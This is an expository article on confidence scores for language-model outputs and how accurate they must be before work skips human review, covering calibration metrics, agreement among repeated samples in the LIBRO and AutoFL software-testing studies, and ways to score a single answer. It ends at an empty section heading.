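# Confidence scores for language-model outputs, and how accurate they must be before high-stakes work is automated

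## Confidence, accuracy and the share of work automated

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, a contract or a medical report, it produces an answer in ordinary language, but some answers are wrong without looking wrong. Organisations that use these models for consequential work have usually had a person check every output. This is safe but slow, and it limits the model's work to what the reviewers can read.

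A confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely an output is to be correct. The operator picks an acceptance threshold, say 0.9, uses every output that scores above it without review, and sends the rest to a person to check. Coverage is the share of all outputs that are accepted without review. The accuracy target is the share of those accepted outputs that must be correct for the work being automated.

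### How a model produces an answer

A model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. At every step the model computes a raw score for each token in the vocabulary, based on all the text so far. A formula called softmax then turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to one:

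$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the raw score of token $i$, and $T$ is a setting called temperature. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-service system has four possible next tokens. At a temperature of 1, a raw score of 2.5 for looking up the order becomes a probability of 0.637, 1.35 for escalating the case becomes 0.202, 1.0 for asking a question becomes 0.142, and −1.0 for denying the request becomes 0.019.

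The software can always pick the most probable token (greedy decoding), or it can sample, using a pseudo-random number to pick each token with a frequency that matches its probability. With sampling, about 64 runs in 100 of the toy system would start by looking up the order and about 20 would start by escalating. The software adds the selected token to the text, the model computes new probabilities from the longer text, and the loop repeats, so one different draw near the beginning can lead to a very different answer. Temperature controls how much the draws vary. At 0.5 the leading token's probability rises to 0.869, and at 2 it falls to 0.453.

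On commercial services, a model's output often varies between runs even with the temperature set to zero, which in practice means greedy decoding and should remove the variation. The main reason, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, is that computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends on the order of the additions, which changes with the number of other requests the server is processing. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect on token probabilities and found it negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A confidence score built from token probabilities can therefore shift between runs, and an answer close to the threshold might pass on one run and go to a reviewer on the next.

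### Why an answer is harder to score than a label

Much of the theory of confidence scores comes from work on classifiers, systems that assign each input one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam". A classifier computes a probability for every label and uses the highest one as its confidence score. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that this method does not carry over to language models, because a language model has no fixed list of answers and computes a new set of probabilities at every token.

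The obvious repair is to multiply the token probabilities together. For a request $x$ and an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens,

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The product shrinks as answers get longer, whatever their merit. Twenty tokens at 0.95 each come to 0.36. Researchers often correct for this by taking the $n$-th root, which brings the figure back to 0.95, but both versions still measure how likely the model was to produce those exact words.

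The probability that a model produces a particular wording is different from the probability that its answer is right, because many wordings share one meaning. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ sequences of twenty tokens, and Geng, Cai and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* that nobody can list every sequence to add up the probabilities of those that agree. If a model asked for the capital of Australia has a probability of 0.4 of answering "Canberra", 0.3 of "It is Canberra", 0.2 of "The capital is Canberra" and 0.1 of "Sydney", the correct meaning has a probability of 0.9, though no single wording gets above 0.4. A model trained on a common misconception can also have a high probability of repeating it. Every confidence score for generated text is therefore an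 indirect estimate, obtained by methods that range from averaging token probabilities to asking the model for a number.

Testing a confidence score also requires judging whether each answer was right, and differences in wording complicate that too. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) graded 10,705 answers from a small model, nearly all of them to reading-comprehension questions, by automatically comparing them with reference answers. They counted 81% of the answers as correct when they used all the available reference wordings, but 74% when they used one reference per question.

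A long answer can be partly right, as when nine of a report's ten claims are true, and a single right-or-wrong verdict can't reflect that. Evaluators can instead judge each claim separately or treat correctness as a matter of degree. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, regard the question as still open for free-form text. The choice matters for automation because if each claim is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, only about 60% of ten-claim reports are free of error. "95% accurate" therefore means little unless it is clear whether the figure refers to claims or whole reports.

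### Calibration

For example, two confidence scores might rate the same 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right. Score A is 0.80 for every answer. Score B is 0.95 for 600 answers, of which 570 are right, and 0.575 for the other 400, of which 230 are right.

A score is calibrated if it matches the results. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. In symbols,

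$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{score} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

Both scores pass. Under Score A, 800 of 1,000 outputs are correct, an accuracy of 0.80. Under Score B, accuracy is 0.95 in one group (570 of 600) and 0.575 in the other (230 of 400).

Real scores take many different values, too many to check one at a time, so the usual measure groups them into bins. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between score and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each:

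$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and mean score. A perfect ECE is zero, which Scores A and B both achieve. The value depends on how the evaluator draws the bins. Because ECE is an average, it can also hide poor calibration among the answers most likely to skip review. If 100 of 1,000 answers score 0.99 but only 90 of them are right, and the other 900 are perfectly calibrated, ECE is only 0.009. Yet those 100 high-scoring answers are wrong ten times as often as their score implies. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe a stricter measure, the largest gap between accuracy and mean score in any one bin.

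The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared distance between the score $p_i$ and the result $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. It is 0.160 for Score A and 0.126 for Score B, a difference that ECE doesn't show. A decomposition that Alves and Vermeersch use explains this difference. Apart from small effects of binning, the Brier score equals the calibration error (squared, unlike in ECE), minus a term called resolution, plus a term fixed by the overall accuracy. Here the fixed term is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.160, and the calibration error is zero for both scores. Resolution measures how far the accuracy of each group of answers departs from the overall 80%. It is zero for Score A, which has only one group, and 0.034 for Score B.

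### Discrimination

Unlike Score A, Score B has discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. The common measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect answer are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher score. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting as half a win. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

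Every pair under Score A is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. For Score B there are 800 × 200 = 160,000 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 96,900 of them and ties in 56,200, which gives an AUROC of 0.78 when each tie counts as half. Partly right answers make the ranking harder in practice. Kang, Bakman and colleagues compared sixteen scoring methods using the model Llama 3 8B. The best AUROC was 0.86 on trivia questions and 0.70 on biographies with many separate facts.

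Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination matters more in use. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it ignores the scores' actual values. If every value of Score B were halved, its AUROC would stay at 0.78, but a reader who took 0.475 as the probability of a correct answer would badly underrate those answers. Alves and Vermeersch consider discrimination more important because poor calibration is easier to fix. An engineer can use a sample of graded answers to rescale badly calibrated scores, but no rescaling that preserves their order can make them better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

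The second view seems right for deciding what to automate, as long as the operator has graded answers from the same kind of work. An operator using the halved Score B could then set the threshold at 0.45 and accept the same 600 answers. Without graded answers, the operator has to take the scores on trust, so calibration matters most.

### Coverage against accuracy

With a threshold of 0.9, Score B accepts 600 answers, a coverage of 60%. Of these, 570 are right and 30 are wrong, an accuracy of 95%. Reviewers check the other 400 answers and find 170 errors, so they spend their time where errors are common. Score A can't separate the answers this way, because any threshold below 0.80 accepts all of them, at 80% accuracy, and any threshold above 0.80 accepts none.

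Score B has limits of its own. If the accuracy target were 97%, its coverage would drop to zero, because it has no way to pick out the best of its top 600. A score with many distinct values lets the operator trade coverage for accuracy more gradually. Alves and Vermeersch measured this trade-off for several scores on the same set of questions, where accepting every answer gives about 81% accuracy. Three of them show how far apart scores can be:

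| Score | ECE | AUROC | Coverage at 90% target | Coverage at 95% target | Coverage at 97% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.22 | 0.88 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Average token probability | 0.11 | 0.80 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Number the model gives when asked | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The score with the lowest calibration error allows no work to be automated, much like Score A, while the one with the highest allows the most. Average token probability has a respectable AUROC and fairly good coverage at the 90% accuracy target, but loses most of that coverage at 95%. AUROC summarises the ranking of all the answers, whereas meeting a demanding target depends only on the few ranked highest, and a handful of confident mistakes among them is enough to miss it. Coverage at the accuracy target is a more direct measure for deciding what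 to automate, and *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) reports it for the automated marking of students' answers.

These figures come from one small two-billion-parameter model, so the ordering of the methods may not hold for larger models. The work was also done by employees of an AI consulting company, which funded it. The larger concern for an operator is that coverage measured on one job is a rather poor guide to coverage on another. In the study's test on six unfamiliar sets of questions, the model's accuracy fell from 81% to 65%, and the best score's coverage at the 95% target fell from 62.1% to 20.7%, even though the threshold was chosen again using the new answers.

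Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public technical reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. Anyone who wants to automate a piece of work therefore has to measure how good the confidence score is on that work's own outputs. They also have to know how accurate the work needs to be, which depends on the consequences of a mistake. A wrong entry in a patient's record, for example, may be harder to put right than a mislabelled support ticket.

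## Agreement among repeated outputs: the software-testing studies of Kang and colleagues

Because sampled outputs vary, an operator can also score an answer by repeating the request and measuring agreement, which is the share of outputs that match. Agreement can serve as a confidence score without access to token probabilities.

The best-known use of the idea is self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022. It samples several chains of reasoning for one problem and returns the most common final answer. According to *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), the premise is that several routes lead to a complex problem's one correct answer, while errors lead to different wrong answers. Wang and colleagues used agreement to choose an answer, but it can also serve as a confidence score for it. In *Strength in Numbers*, Portillo Wightman, Delucia and Dredze (2023) put multiple-choice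 questions to GPT-3 and two other models in many different wordings. Agreement among the replies was better calibrated than the probability a model gave its answer to a single wording.

Sungmin Kang and colleagues at KAIST in South Korea applied the idea to software testing, which suits it because a computer can run much of what the model writes. Their system LIBRO writes tests for reported bugs, and their system AutoFL looks for the code that causes a failure.

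### LIBRO: from a bug report to a test

When a user reports a bug, a developer usually tries to reproduce it by writing a test, a short piece of code that fails while the bug is present and passes once it is gone. *Large Language Models are Few-shot Testers* (Kang, Yoon and Yoo, 2022) introduced LIBRO, a system that automates this step. One of the paper's examples is a report that some "equals" methods in a Java mathematics library return true when both inputs are NaN ("not a number", the value for an undefined result), although the relevant standard requires false. The report contains no code to copy, so the system has to work out from the prose what the program should have done.

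LIBRO handles a report in five steps:

1. It places the report in a prompt after two worked examples and ends the prompt with the opening words of a Java test, which the model then continues.
2. It samples 50 candidate tests at a temperature of 0.7. The model was Codex, a programming model from OpenAI.
3. It inserts each candidate into the existing test file with the most similar vocabulary, adds missing import statements and runs the candidate on the faulty program.
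4. It discards candidates that do not compile, and those that pass, since a test that passes has not exposed the bug.
5. It groups the remaining candidates by error type and error message. If the largest group is no bigger than an agreement threshold, the developer sees nothing for that bug.

The last step is necessary because a test can fail for the wrong reason. For a bug in the tool Checkstyle, one candidate test failed only because it referred to a file that did not exist. The failure alone does not show that such a test is useless. Kang, Yoon and Yoo reasoned that if many independent attempts fail in the same way, the model has probably understood the bug.

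LIBRO ranks the surviving tests for each bug that clears the threshold. It first lists tests whose failure matches the behaviour described in the bug report, then tests from larger groups, then shorter tests. The list alternates between groups because tests that fail in the same way are likely to be right or wrong together.

The main trial used 750 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real faults in Java projects. A test counted as correct if it failed on the faulty version of the program and passed on the version that the developers had fixed. LIBRO produced at least one correct test for 251 bugs, or 33.5%. It produced at least one failing test for 570, so without an agreement rule more than half of the bugs shown to a developer would have come with no correct test at all. Raising the threshold improves the odds but leaves fewer bugs to show:

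| Size that the largest group must exceed | Bugs shown | Share of all 750 bugs | Shown bugs with at least one correct test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 570 | 76% | 44% |
| 1 | 350 | 47% | 63% |
| 10 | about 125 | 17% | 84% |

With the threshold at 1, LIBRO drops 220 bugs, including 32 for which it had generated a correct test. The other 188 had no correct test. With the threshold at 10, it drops more than half of the bugs it had reproduced.

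The right-hand column, which the paper calls precision, somewhat overstates LIBRO's performance because it counts a bug as a success if any test for it is correct, however low that test is ranked. With the threshold at 1, the top-ranked test was correct for 149 of the 350 bugs (43%), and at least one of the top five was correct for 199 (57%). At the stricter threshold, the top five included a correct test for 80% of the bugs shown.

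Codex had probably seen the Defects4J projects during its training, so the researchers also collected 31 bugs from after its training data ended. LIBRO reproduced 10 of them (32%), almost the same rate as before. The researchers consider the ranking results consistent too, but LIBRO suggested tests for 21 of the newer bugs and had a correct one in the top three for only 7 (33%), compared with 53% on Defects4J. A sample of 21 is too small to establish whether the accuracy declined or carried over.

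In a larger follow-up, *Evaluating Diverse Large Language Models for Automatic and General Bug Reproduction*, Kang, Yoon and colleagues (2023) ran LIBRO with 15 models, 11 of them open-source, and reported that its precision can reach 90%. They checked the agreement rule on the best models from each family and found that a higher threshold generally raised precision. The exception was a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, for which a higher threshold did not raise precision. With the original prompt, this version wrote whole test files where LIBRO expected a single test, and it reproduced only 72 bugs, against 164 for the March version. With a reworded prompt, it reproduced 168. An operator who relies on agreement therefore has to recheck the score whenever the supplier updates the model.

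The follow-up also varied the temperature, using an open model called StarCoder. The AUROC stayed between 0.76 and 0.80 at every setting except zero, where nearly all the outputs were identical. The researchers could not explain why it held steady even at low temperatures, where outputs resemble each other anyway and agreement might be expected to mean little. The useful thresholds did change with temperature. At low temperatures only a large group of agreeing outputs was a good sign, while at high temperatures a small one could be enough, so a threshold chosen at one temperature is unsafe at another.

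### AutoFL: from a failing test to the faulty code

*A Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of LLM-Based Explainable Fault Localization* (Kang, An and Yoo, 2023) presents AutoFL, which uses a language model to look for the methods (named blocks of code) that caused a test to fail. Because a whole project is too long for the model to process at once, AutoFL gives it the failing test and the error message, along with functions for listing the code that the test ran and for fetching any method's text. After at most ten function calls, the model writes an explanation of the bug, followed by its prediction of which method or methods are most likely to be at fault.

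AutoFL repeats the whole search five times and treats each run as one vote, divided equally among the methods that the run named. For a method $m$,

$$\text{score}(m) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{k=1}^{R}\frac{[m \in r_k]}{|r_k|}$$

where $R$ is the number of runs, $r_k$ is the set of methods named in run $k$, and the square bracket equals 1 if $m$ is in that set and 0 if it isn't. In the paper's example, two runs name method B alone, two name B together with one other method, and one run leaves it out. B earns 0.5, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, which average 0.6. The other methods score 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so B goes to the top of the list, and the highest score, 0.6, becomes the confidence score for the whole search.

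The confidence score reaches 1 only if every run names the same single method. It falls when runs disagree or when a run names several candidates. The formula does not calibrate it, and Kang, An and Yoo tested only how well the score separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

Kang and colleagues ran AutoFL with GPT-3.5 on 798 bugs, 353 in Java and 445 in Python. They measured how well confidence tracked success using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between the confidence score and a correct first guess was 0.57 for Java and 0.52 for Python. These correlations are solid, but an operator can't work out from them how many answers a threshold would pass or how many of those would be right.

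Kim, Kang and colleagues report those figures in a later study, *Lachesis* (2025). They ran AutoFL ten times on each of 456 bugs, all of which had a single faulty method. Its first guess was right for 307 bugs, or 67%. Of the guesses with a confidence score of at least 0.5, 82% were right. Their figures imply that 312 of the 456 guesses met that threshold, of which 255 were right and 57 wrong. The AUROC was 0.82.

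Lachesis is a predictor designed to improve on the vote by examining how the runs reached their answers. It represents the ten runs as a matrix or a network of steps, recording which functions the model called and on which parts of the code, and a small neural network learns from past cases which patterns lead to a correct answer. Its best version had an AUROC of 0.79, slightly below the plain vote, so it did not improve the scoring of finished answers. A version given only the shape of the network of steps, without their contents, reached 0.78. Kim and colleagues think Lachesis could be useful for stopping hopeless searches early, since the vote requires every run to finish.

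AutoFL's explanations were much weaker than its guesses about location. Two of the researchers rated 300 explanations covering 60 Java bugs, and judged 20% accurate, meaning that they gave a detailed and correct account of why the bug occurred. At least one of the five explanations was accurate for 56.7% of the bugs. The confidence score helped to pick out the better ones, but only up to a point:

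| Confidence score for the location | Explanations rated | Accurate | Containing a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 120 | 10% | 24% |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 80 | 24% | 29% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 65 | 26% | 25% |
| 0.75 and above | 35 | 34% | 31% |

The highest-confidence row covers only seven bugs, so its percentages are rough. Still, false statements were no less common when the runs agreed. The votes are on a method's name, and a model can name the right method but explain the bug incorrectly. Scoring the explanations by agreement would require a way to group texts by meaning.

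### What these accuracies are good enough for

With both systems, a developer looks at everything the software shows. The agreement threshold only filters out suggestions unlikely to be worth a developer's time, so setting it well matters much less than setting an acceptance threshold well.

At LIBRO's stricter setting, about 16 of every 100 bugs shown come without a correct test. A developer can tolerate that because a wrong suggestion only wastes some reading time. Developers can run a test in seconds and see whether its failure resembles the one described in the bug report, and a correct test should pass once the bug is fixed.

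Even so, wrong suggestions hindered some developers when Kang, An and Yoo watched 16 professionals use AutoFL. Each had about an hour to debug two problems, with ten explanations for each bug. Four found it confusing that some explanations proposed changing the test, and two said that inadequate fixes or locations had wasted their time. Seven read the explanations from top to bottom without consulting the ranked list of locations. One developer suggested attaching a confidence value to each explanation.

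Neither study tested a use in which errors would go unseen. Kang, Yoon and Yoo raise the possibility of a tool that adds confirmed tests to a project automatically, but their experiments measure suggestions. Copying a dose into a patient's record has no equivalent of running the test. At the same 84%, 16 of every 100 entries would be wrong, and those errors might be discovered late or never. The figures therefore support using agreement to decide what a developer should look at, but not removing the developer.

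### Why agreement tracks correctness, and when it fails

Suppose that each run has a probability $p$ of answering a particular question correctly. Let $C$ be the probability that two wrong runs give the same wrong answer, a quantity that Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, calls the collision index. Two runs agree on the right answer with probability $p^2$, and on a wrong one with probability $(1-p)^2C$, so

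$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{two runs agree}) = \frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2\,C}$$

If $p$ is 0.4 and the wrong runs spread evenly over six different answers, $C$ is 1/6, and an answer that two runs share is right 73% of the time, compared with 40% for a single run. If the wrong runs all give the same answer, $C$ is 1, and a shared answer is right only 31% of the time, which is worse than a single run.

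A majority vote over many runs makes that second case even worse. The wrong answer gets 60% of the votes on average, so it wins almost every time, though a single run would be right 40% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) documents this in small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. According to Althoubi's summary, voting lowered accuracy on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for another.

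Two wrong outputs seldom match by chance in software testing, because a project can contain a great many methods and a faulty test can fail with many different error messages. Chance matches are common when a question has only four options. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found a similar difference in how well agreement predicts a correct majority answer for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. The rank correlations ran from 0.31 to 0.59 on competition mathematics, where an answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, and from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA Diamond, where each question has four options.

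Wrong runs can also agree because every run uses the same model and request, so a misleading bug report or an error learned in training affects them all. More samples give a more precise estimate of how often the model produces each answer, but they can't show that the most frequent answer is wrong. Kang, Yoon and Yoo examined 40 reports that LIBRO had failed on. In 11, the report was so poor that a person would have struggled too, and in 8, the model had misidentified what the program was supposed to do. If most of the 50 candidates are based on the same misunderstanding, they may well fail in the same way and form a large, convincing group.

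In 2025, Tan and colleagues studied errors where every sampled answer had the same wrong meaning, and Althoubi summarises their results. They sampled fifteen answers to each question. A detector based on the spread of meanings had an AUROC of 0.88 on errors where the samples varied, but only 0.46 on the unanimous errors, which is slightly worse than guessing. Larger models made unanimous errors at least as often as smaller ones.

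Evidence from outside the model can help identify some of these cases. In a preliminary experiment, Kang, An and Yoo asked GPT-3.5 to write repairs based on each AutoFL explanation and counted how many made a failing test pass. They then gave extra weight in the vote to runs whose explanations led to working repairs. This improved the prediction of correct first guesses by up to 5.4%, measured by the area under a curve of precision against recall (the share of correct guesses that the threshold keeps). The gain is small, but running a repair tests the explanation against the program itself, whereas counting more votes from the same model does not.

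### Agreement in models of 2025 and 2026

Codex, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 belong to an earlier generation, and OpenAI withdrew access to Codex in March 2023. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which raises $p$ in the formula above. Recent work on examination questions suggests that they also repeat a larger share of their mistakes.

In Ding's audit, 53 participants in a graduate computing course sampled 50 answers to each of their assigned questions. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4.1 reached an agreement of at least 0.8 in 77% of the results, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level in 62% of the results on the same questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. The larger model repeated its answers more often but was no more accurate overall. In a separate comparison, asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step cut the error rate among its high-agreement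 answers from 39% to 28%.

The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record which version of each model they used, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Ding reran 48 of the questions with recorded versions and found the same pattern. Average agreement was 0.89 for GPT-4.1 and 0.82 for GPT-4.1 mini, and each had a majority accuracy of 48%. Althoubi reports that majority accuracy fell from 50% to 29% when Ding shuffled the order of the options, which suggests that some of the agreement came from the model favouring positions on the list rather than from its knowledge of science.

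GPT-4.1 answers without the long internal reasoning that many current models carry out first. To isolate the effect of that reasoning, Althoubi used Qwen3, an open model family whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the model. Althoubi tested two model sizes on five sets of questions, with eight runs per question. In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was on. The collision index rose from 0.65 to 0.77 for the smaller model on GPQA Diamond, and the median rise across the ten comparisons was 0.13.

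One possible explanation is that reasoning leaves only the hardest questions unsolved, and that the model tends to repeat the same mistakes on those with or without reasoning. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparisons using only questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. One of the ten comparisons had too few such questions to include, and the other nine showed the same effect.

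Reasoning also prevents many errors. The share of questions that most runs got wrong fell from 37% to 14% on average, which overall roughly offset the harm that repeated errors did to voting. An operator who adds reasoning can therefore expect fewer wrong answers, but agreement will be less useful for spotting those that remain. Althoubi also tried weighting the votes by other confidence signals, but none of the 280 combinations of weighting method, model and question set beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of comparisons.

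When a model is already highly accurate, agreement among its answers does little to separate right from wrong. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports results from running frontier models five times per question on the admission test for American law schools. The models gave the same answer in all five runs on 92% to 97% of the 77 questions in an official test, and they also repeated their few errors in all five. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, majority voting corrected only 18 of GPT-5's first answers. Accepting every unanimous answer would automate about nine-tenths of this work at high accuracy, but the agreement rule adds little to the model's own accuracy because most of the wrong answers are unanimous too.

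Adding a model from another company should remove some of the shared errors, since its training differs, but agreement between the two models is still not independent confirmation. In an exploratory check of three of Anthropic's Claude models, Ding found that the most capable one was overconfident in the same way as GPT-4.1. The two smaller ones also shared more wrong answers with GPT than chance would produce.

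## Short factual questions: ways to score a single answer

Agreement works as a score only if a program can tell when two outputs match, which is easy for method names and error messages. Short factual questions are nearly as easy to check, because a program can compare a brief answer with a reference. Researchers developed most other confidence scores on such questions. Common test sets include TriviaQA (quiz questions), PopQA (questions about subjects ranging from famous to obscure), and MMLU (multiple-choice exams).

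Six methods are in wide use, and an operator's choice depends first on access to the model:

| Method | What the operator needs | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised token probability | The probability of each token | None |
| Asking whether the answer is true | The probability of the token "true" | One short request |
| Asking for a percentage | Text only | A few more tokens |
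| Another model's probabilities | A second model that reveals its probabilities | One answer from the second model |
| Semantic entropy | Text only, and a model that compares meanings | About ten more answers, plus the comparisons |
| Classifier on internal activations | The model's internal state, and graded answers for training | Almost none |

### Token probability

Software usually computes length-normalised token probability, the $n$-th root introduced earlier, from an average of logarithms:

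$$s(y) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

The model already computes these probabilities, so the score takes no extra computation if the supplier reveals them. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) reports that the probabilities were unavailable for GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 in November 2023, and *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) still lists them as unavailable for the Claude models.

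Averaging across tokens can hide a low probability on the token that matters. If a model gives a doubtful name a probability of 0.4, a one-token answer scores 0.4. If the same name follows three routine tokens at 0.99 each, the score, taken as a geometric mean, rises to 0.79. A false statement can also score well when each word follows naturally from the ones before it, as in "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", an example from *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023).

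Further training can also shift the score. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tracked average log-probabilities while models trained on examples of a task. Many scores rose from one training pass to the next, often while the quality of those answers fell. The threshold therefore needs to be reset after fine-tuning, as it does after a supplier's update.

### Asking whether the answer is true

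Kadavath and colleagues proposed a more direct question in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). The operator shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and uses the probability of the token "true" as the score. The answer's wording affects this score less, because "Canberra" and "It is Canberra" make the same claim and should score about the same.

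The model checks its answer with the same knowledge that produced it, so a misconception that caused a wrong answer can also lead the model to approve it. Xiong and colleagues tested a related method, self-probing, for models that provide only text. The model gives its answer in one chat session and the probability that the answer is right in another. The method is based on the idea that people spot other people's mistakes more easily than their own.

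In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that eleven models tended to be overconfident even when judging answers they had not written. The researchers gave the models ready-made answers, about half of them deliberately false, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct.

### Asking for a percentage

The simplest method for a closed model is to ask for a probability along with the answer. Early studies seemed to disagree about how well this works. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, all trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns which outputs people prefer and the language model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. It found that the models' stated confidence was typically better calibrated than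 their token probabilities, often with half the expected calibration error.

In the same year, Xiong and colleagues found that stated confidence was far too high. Most of the numbers were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and accuracy was well below them. This is compatible with the finding by Tian and colleagues, who compared stated confidence with token probabilities that human-feedback training may have distorted. If those probabilities had a large error, stated confidence could have half as much and still be inaccurate.

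Stated confidence had poor discrimination as well as poor calibration. Shrivastava and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.65 for GPT-4's stated confidence and 0.52 for GPT-3.5's. For Llama 2, an open model from Meta, the AUROC was 0.55 for stated confidence and 0.74 for token probability. One reason for the poor discrimination is that stated confidence is coarse, as with Score A. GPT-4 gave exactly 0.9 on half the questions. Using 24 wordings of the request made little difference.

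More elaborate prompts help somewhat. Xiong and colleagues asked models to rate each step of their reasoning and multiplied the ratings, so five steps at 0.9 give 0.59. They also used a method from Tian and colleagues, which makes the model consider alternatives by asking for several guesses with a probability for each. Suitable prompts cut the calibration error substantially, but it remained difficult to tell right answers from wrong ones by their scores.

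The models of 2024 were still extremely overconfident. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo 250 questions about logical fallacies. Both gave every answer a confidence of 100, though only about two-thirds of the answers were right. Pawitan and Holmes also asked models to reconsider their answers, using persistence as a sign of confidence. On questions about causes, Mistral Large 2 kept 13% of its answers after one wording of the request and 98% after another, which followed a question about its confidence. Persistence that depends so heavily on phrasing is a poor basis for a threshold.

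### Borrowing another model's probabilities

If a model's own probabilities are hidden, another model's can be used instead. Shrivastava and colleagues had Llama 2 answer the same questions as GPT-4, then used the probability of each Llama 2 answer as the confidence score for GPT-4's answer. This works because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. Even a smaller version of Llama 2, with an accuracy of only 47%, produced scores about as good as the stronger models' stated confidence, or better.

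However, Llama 2 is not given GPT-4's answer, so if GPT-4 makes a mistake on a question that is easy for Llama 2, the wrong answer gets a high score.

Shrivastava and colleagues measured their results by the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, which is different from AUROC. It is the average accuracy of the accepted answers as coverage runs from 0 to 100%, accepting the highest scores first:

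$$\text{Area} = \int_0^1 A(c)\,dc$$

Here $A(c)$ is the accuracy on the fraction $c$ of answers with the highest scores. A random score has an area equal to the model's overall accuracy. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the area is 0.80 for Score A and about 0.91 for Score B, compared with AUROCs of 0.5 and 0.78. Because the area rises with accuracy, a more accurate model can have a larger area than a less accurate one even if its scores rank answers less well.

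The main test used 12 sets of multiple-choice questions, on which GPT-4's average accuracy was 73.5%:

| Score for GPT-4's answers | Area under the accuracy-coverage curve |
|---|---|
| Random | 73.5% |
| GPT-4's stated confidence | 80.5% |
| Llama 2's probability | 82.1% |
| Repeated sampling of GPT-4 | 82.8% |
| Stated confidence mixed with Llama 2's probability | 83.4% |
| The same mixture combined with repeated sampling | 84.6% |

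At that accuracy, a score that ranked every right answer above every wrong one would have an area of about 96%. The best method's area was therefore about halfway between that of a random score and that of a perfect one, and the method required sampling GPT-4 several times.

The mixture is a weighted average, and a weight of only 0.001 on Llama 2's probability works well. Suppose GPT-4 states a confidence of 0.9 for two answers, and Llama 2's probabilities for them are 0.8 and 0.4. The mixed scores are 0.8999 and 0.8995, which breaks the tie. Much of the gain came from separating GPT-4's many identical scores.

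### Semantic entropy

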